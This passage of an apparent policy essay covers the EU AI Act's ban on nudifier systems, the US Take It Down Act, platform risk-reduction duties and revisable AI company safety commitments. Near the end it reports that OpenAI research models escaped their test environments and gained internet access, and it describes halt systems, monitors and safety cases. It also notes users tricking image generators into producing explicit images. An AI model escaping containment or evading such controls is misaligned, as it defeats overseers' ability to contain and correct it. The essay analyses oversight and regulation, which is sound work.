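| Removal after notice | US Take It Down Act | A valid request arrived and the image stayed up for more than 48 hours |

#### The European ban

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added a ban on "nudifier" systems to the European Union's AI Act. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026. The member states and the European Parliament each introduced a version of it in March, around two months after the Grok scandal. The Commission's original proposal did not include a ban.

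The article's first part reads like a ban on an outcome. Nobody may market, put into service or use an AI system that generates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", unless that person has given consent that is "freely-given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". If the article contained only this part, a company would break it the first time a user tricked its image generator into producing such material.

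A later paragraph narrows the ban for companies that offer AI systems, which the Act calls "providers". (Its "deployers" are people or organisations that use a system.) A provider breaks the law if the system's intended purpose is to make such material. Otherwise, it breaks the law only if the material is "a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that doesn't require significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards to reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

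For a general image generator, the law therefore requires a promise to maintain safeguards that meet a quality standard. The word "reproducible" also implies a rate, but the law doesn't specify one. An outcome that Grok produced in 45 of 55 attempts is reproducible by any reading, but if a determined user gets one prohibited image in 100,000 attempts, a provider could plausibly call it a fluke.

The recitals, which explain a regulation but don't bind anyone, loosen the standard slightly. They treat safeguards as adequate if these match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material. Companies will certainly quote "sufficiently reduce", which is weaker than "reliably prevent". But they need evidence to satisfy "demonstrably", and they have to keep up as the state of the art changes. After Reuters's comparison, xAI could hardly have argued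 that nobody knew how to refuse such requests. According to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*, members of the Parliament had earlier proposed exempting systems with "effective safety measures". That wording was arguably stricter, since a reasonable safeguard may still not work.

The ban doesn't cover bikini pictures, because the recitals exclude partly nude images that don't reveal intimate parts. Many of the images in Reuters's tests would therefore probably have been lawful under it. The article also covers audio, and the recitals mention a credible imitation of a person's voice. If Vance's app has European subscribers, an explicit scene in her voice may count as material showing an identifiable person "engaged in sexually explicit activities", though a court might decide that describing sex aloud isn't the same as engaging in it. Her licence rules out sexual use,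 so it would be easy to show that she didn't consent.

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) found that nine of the ten most-visited nudifier sites still opened in Germany and Italy on the ban's first day. The sites had 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Most seemed to rely on a checkbox where the user confirms that the person in the photo has consented.

Undressing a real person without consent would have caused the harm the law forbids, so the investigators uploaded a realistic picture of someone who doesn't exist. None of the ten sites rejected it because of its content, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result free. But an invented person is not "identifiable", so those six results don't prove a violation. A site could claim that it blocks photos of real people and let this one through because it recognised a fake. Mantzarlis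 concludes that regulators need either a full view of how the sites process images or a legal way to test them with donated photos. Attestation of a site's filter would help regulators see how it processes images, if the site agreed to it.

#### Removal after notice

The US Take It Down Act, signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of someone without consent, including realistic AI fakes. A separate duty for platforms took effect a year later. After a valid request from the person shown, a platform must remove the image "not later than 48 hours after receiving such request" and "make reasonable efforts to identify and remove any known identical copies". The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty.

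A platform can meet a two-day takedown duty without predicting what its users or models will do, and the victim can check by reloading the page. But an image can spread within an hour, and the victim has to find it before requesting its removal. The duty mainly covers services that provide a forum for users' content, so it would do little about a chatbot that gives an image privately to the person who asked for it. That person can then post it on a different site, where the victim has to find it and request removal again.

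The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms to use "proportionate measures" to prevent people from encountering the worst illegal content, and to take it down swiftly once they know about it. The EU's Digital Services Act similarly requires large platforms to reduce risks with reasonable and effective measures. On 3 December, the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026) applied that duty to scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. The Commission cited missing measures, such as better detection of fake accounts, and a known risk that had stayed much the same through four annual reports. It did not need to show that Meta had promised to stop every scam. Meta can still respond, and a final decision could bring a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

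The Commission had opened those proceedings in April 2024, so it took more than two and a half years to reach a preliminary view. A duty of reasonable measures is fairer to companies than an outcome ban, because it doesn't punish them for a failure that nobody could have prevented. But it is much slower to enforce, since the authority has to understand the safeguards before it can call them inadequate. For content that a company can block almost completely with little effect on lawful users, such as images of child abuse, a stricter rule would probably be worth the occasional unfairness.

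### Commitments that a company can revise

Many of the promises AI developers make to governments about their most capable models began as policies the developers wrote for themselves. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic committed to pause training if a model's dangerous abilities advanced faster than the company's safeguards. This was a strong promise because Anthropic specified something it would give up.

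In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally. It argued that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful ones would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. It also said that no single company could achieve some of the strongest protections, such as security against hostile governments. It instead promised to publish regular risk reports and safety goals, and separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

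The argument about competitors is serious, but Anthropic also had competitors in 2023. Outsiders had valued the pledge because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive, and Anthropic withdrew it as stopping became more expensive, though it did so openly. A company that kept the pledge on its website while planning to ignore it would mislead everyone who relied on it, and could face a claim like the one California has brought against OpenAI. The risk reports also gave outsiders something to dispute, as METR did when it questioned Anthropic's account of how much AI was speeding up its research.

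OpenAI tightened its controls after its models escaped their test environments. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes how the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited internet access. OpenAI now trains such models without live internet access, and a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. The company also requires *safety cases* and a review before staff can use a research model, and again before release.

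A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear industry has long used them. Their advantage over a list of safeguards is that the people who want to go ahead have to explain why the safeguards are sufficient. For a model kept away from the internet, the case might argue that the network has no outside connection, that testers failed to find one, and that a monitor would stop the model if the testers had missed one. A critic can then challenge each step. The weakness is that OpenAI both writes the argument and decides whether it is good enough. In Britain, a nuclear operator also writes its own safety case, but it has to satisfy a government regulator.

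The 35-second limit is easier to verify than the rest, because an inspector could order a halt and time it. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases, which is some evidence that the requirements constrain the company, and also a reason to expect pressure to relax them.

Governments can make revisable commitments harder to drop without writing the details themselves. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They may change it, but they have to publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days, and the state can seek penalties for materially false statements about their compliance. Under that law, a developer could still abandon a pledge to pause, as long as it explained why.

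The EU's AI Office can make commitments binding when a company under investigation offers them, Cuatrecasas explains. If the Office investigated Vance's app, the company might offer to run a tested filter on every reply and to block any reported trick within 24 hours. Once the Office made these commitments binding, the company could no longer loosen them by editing its website.
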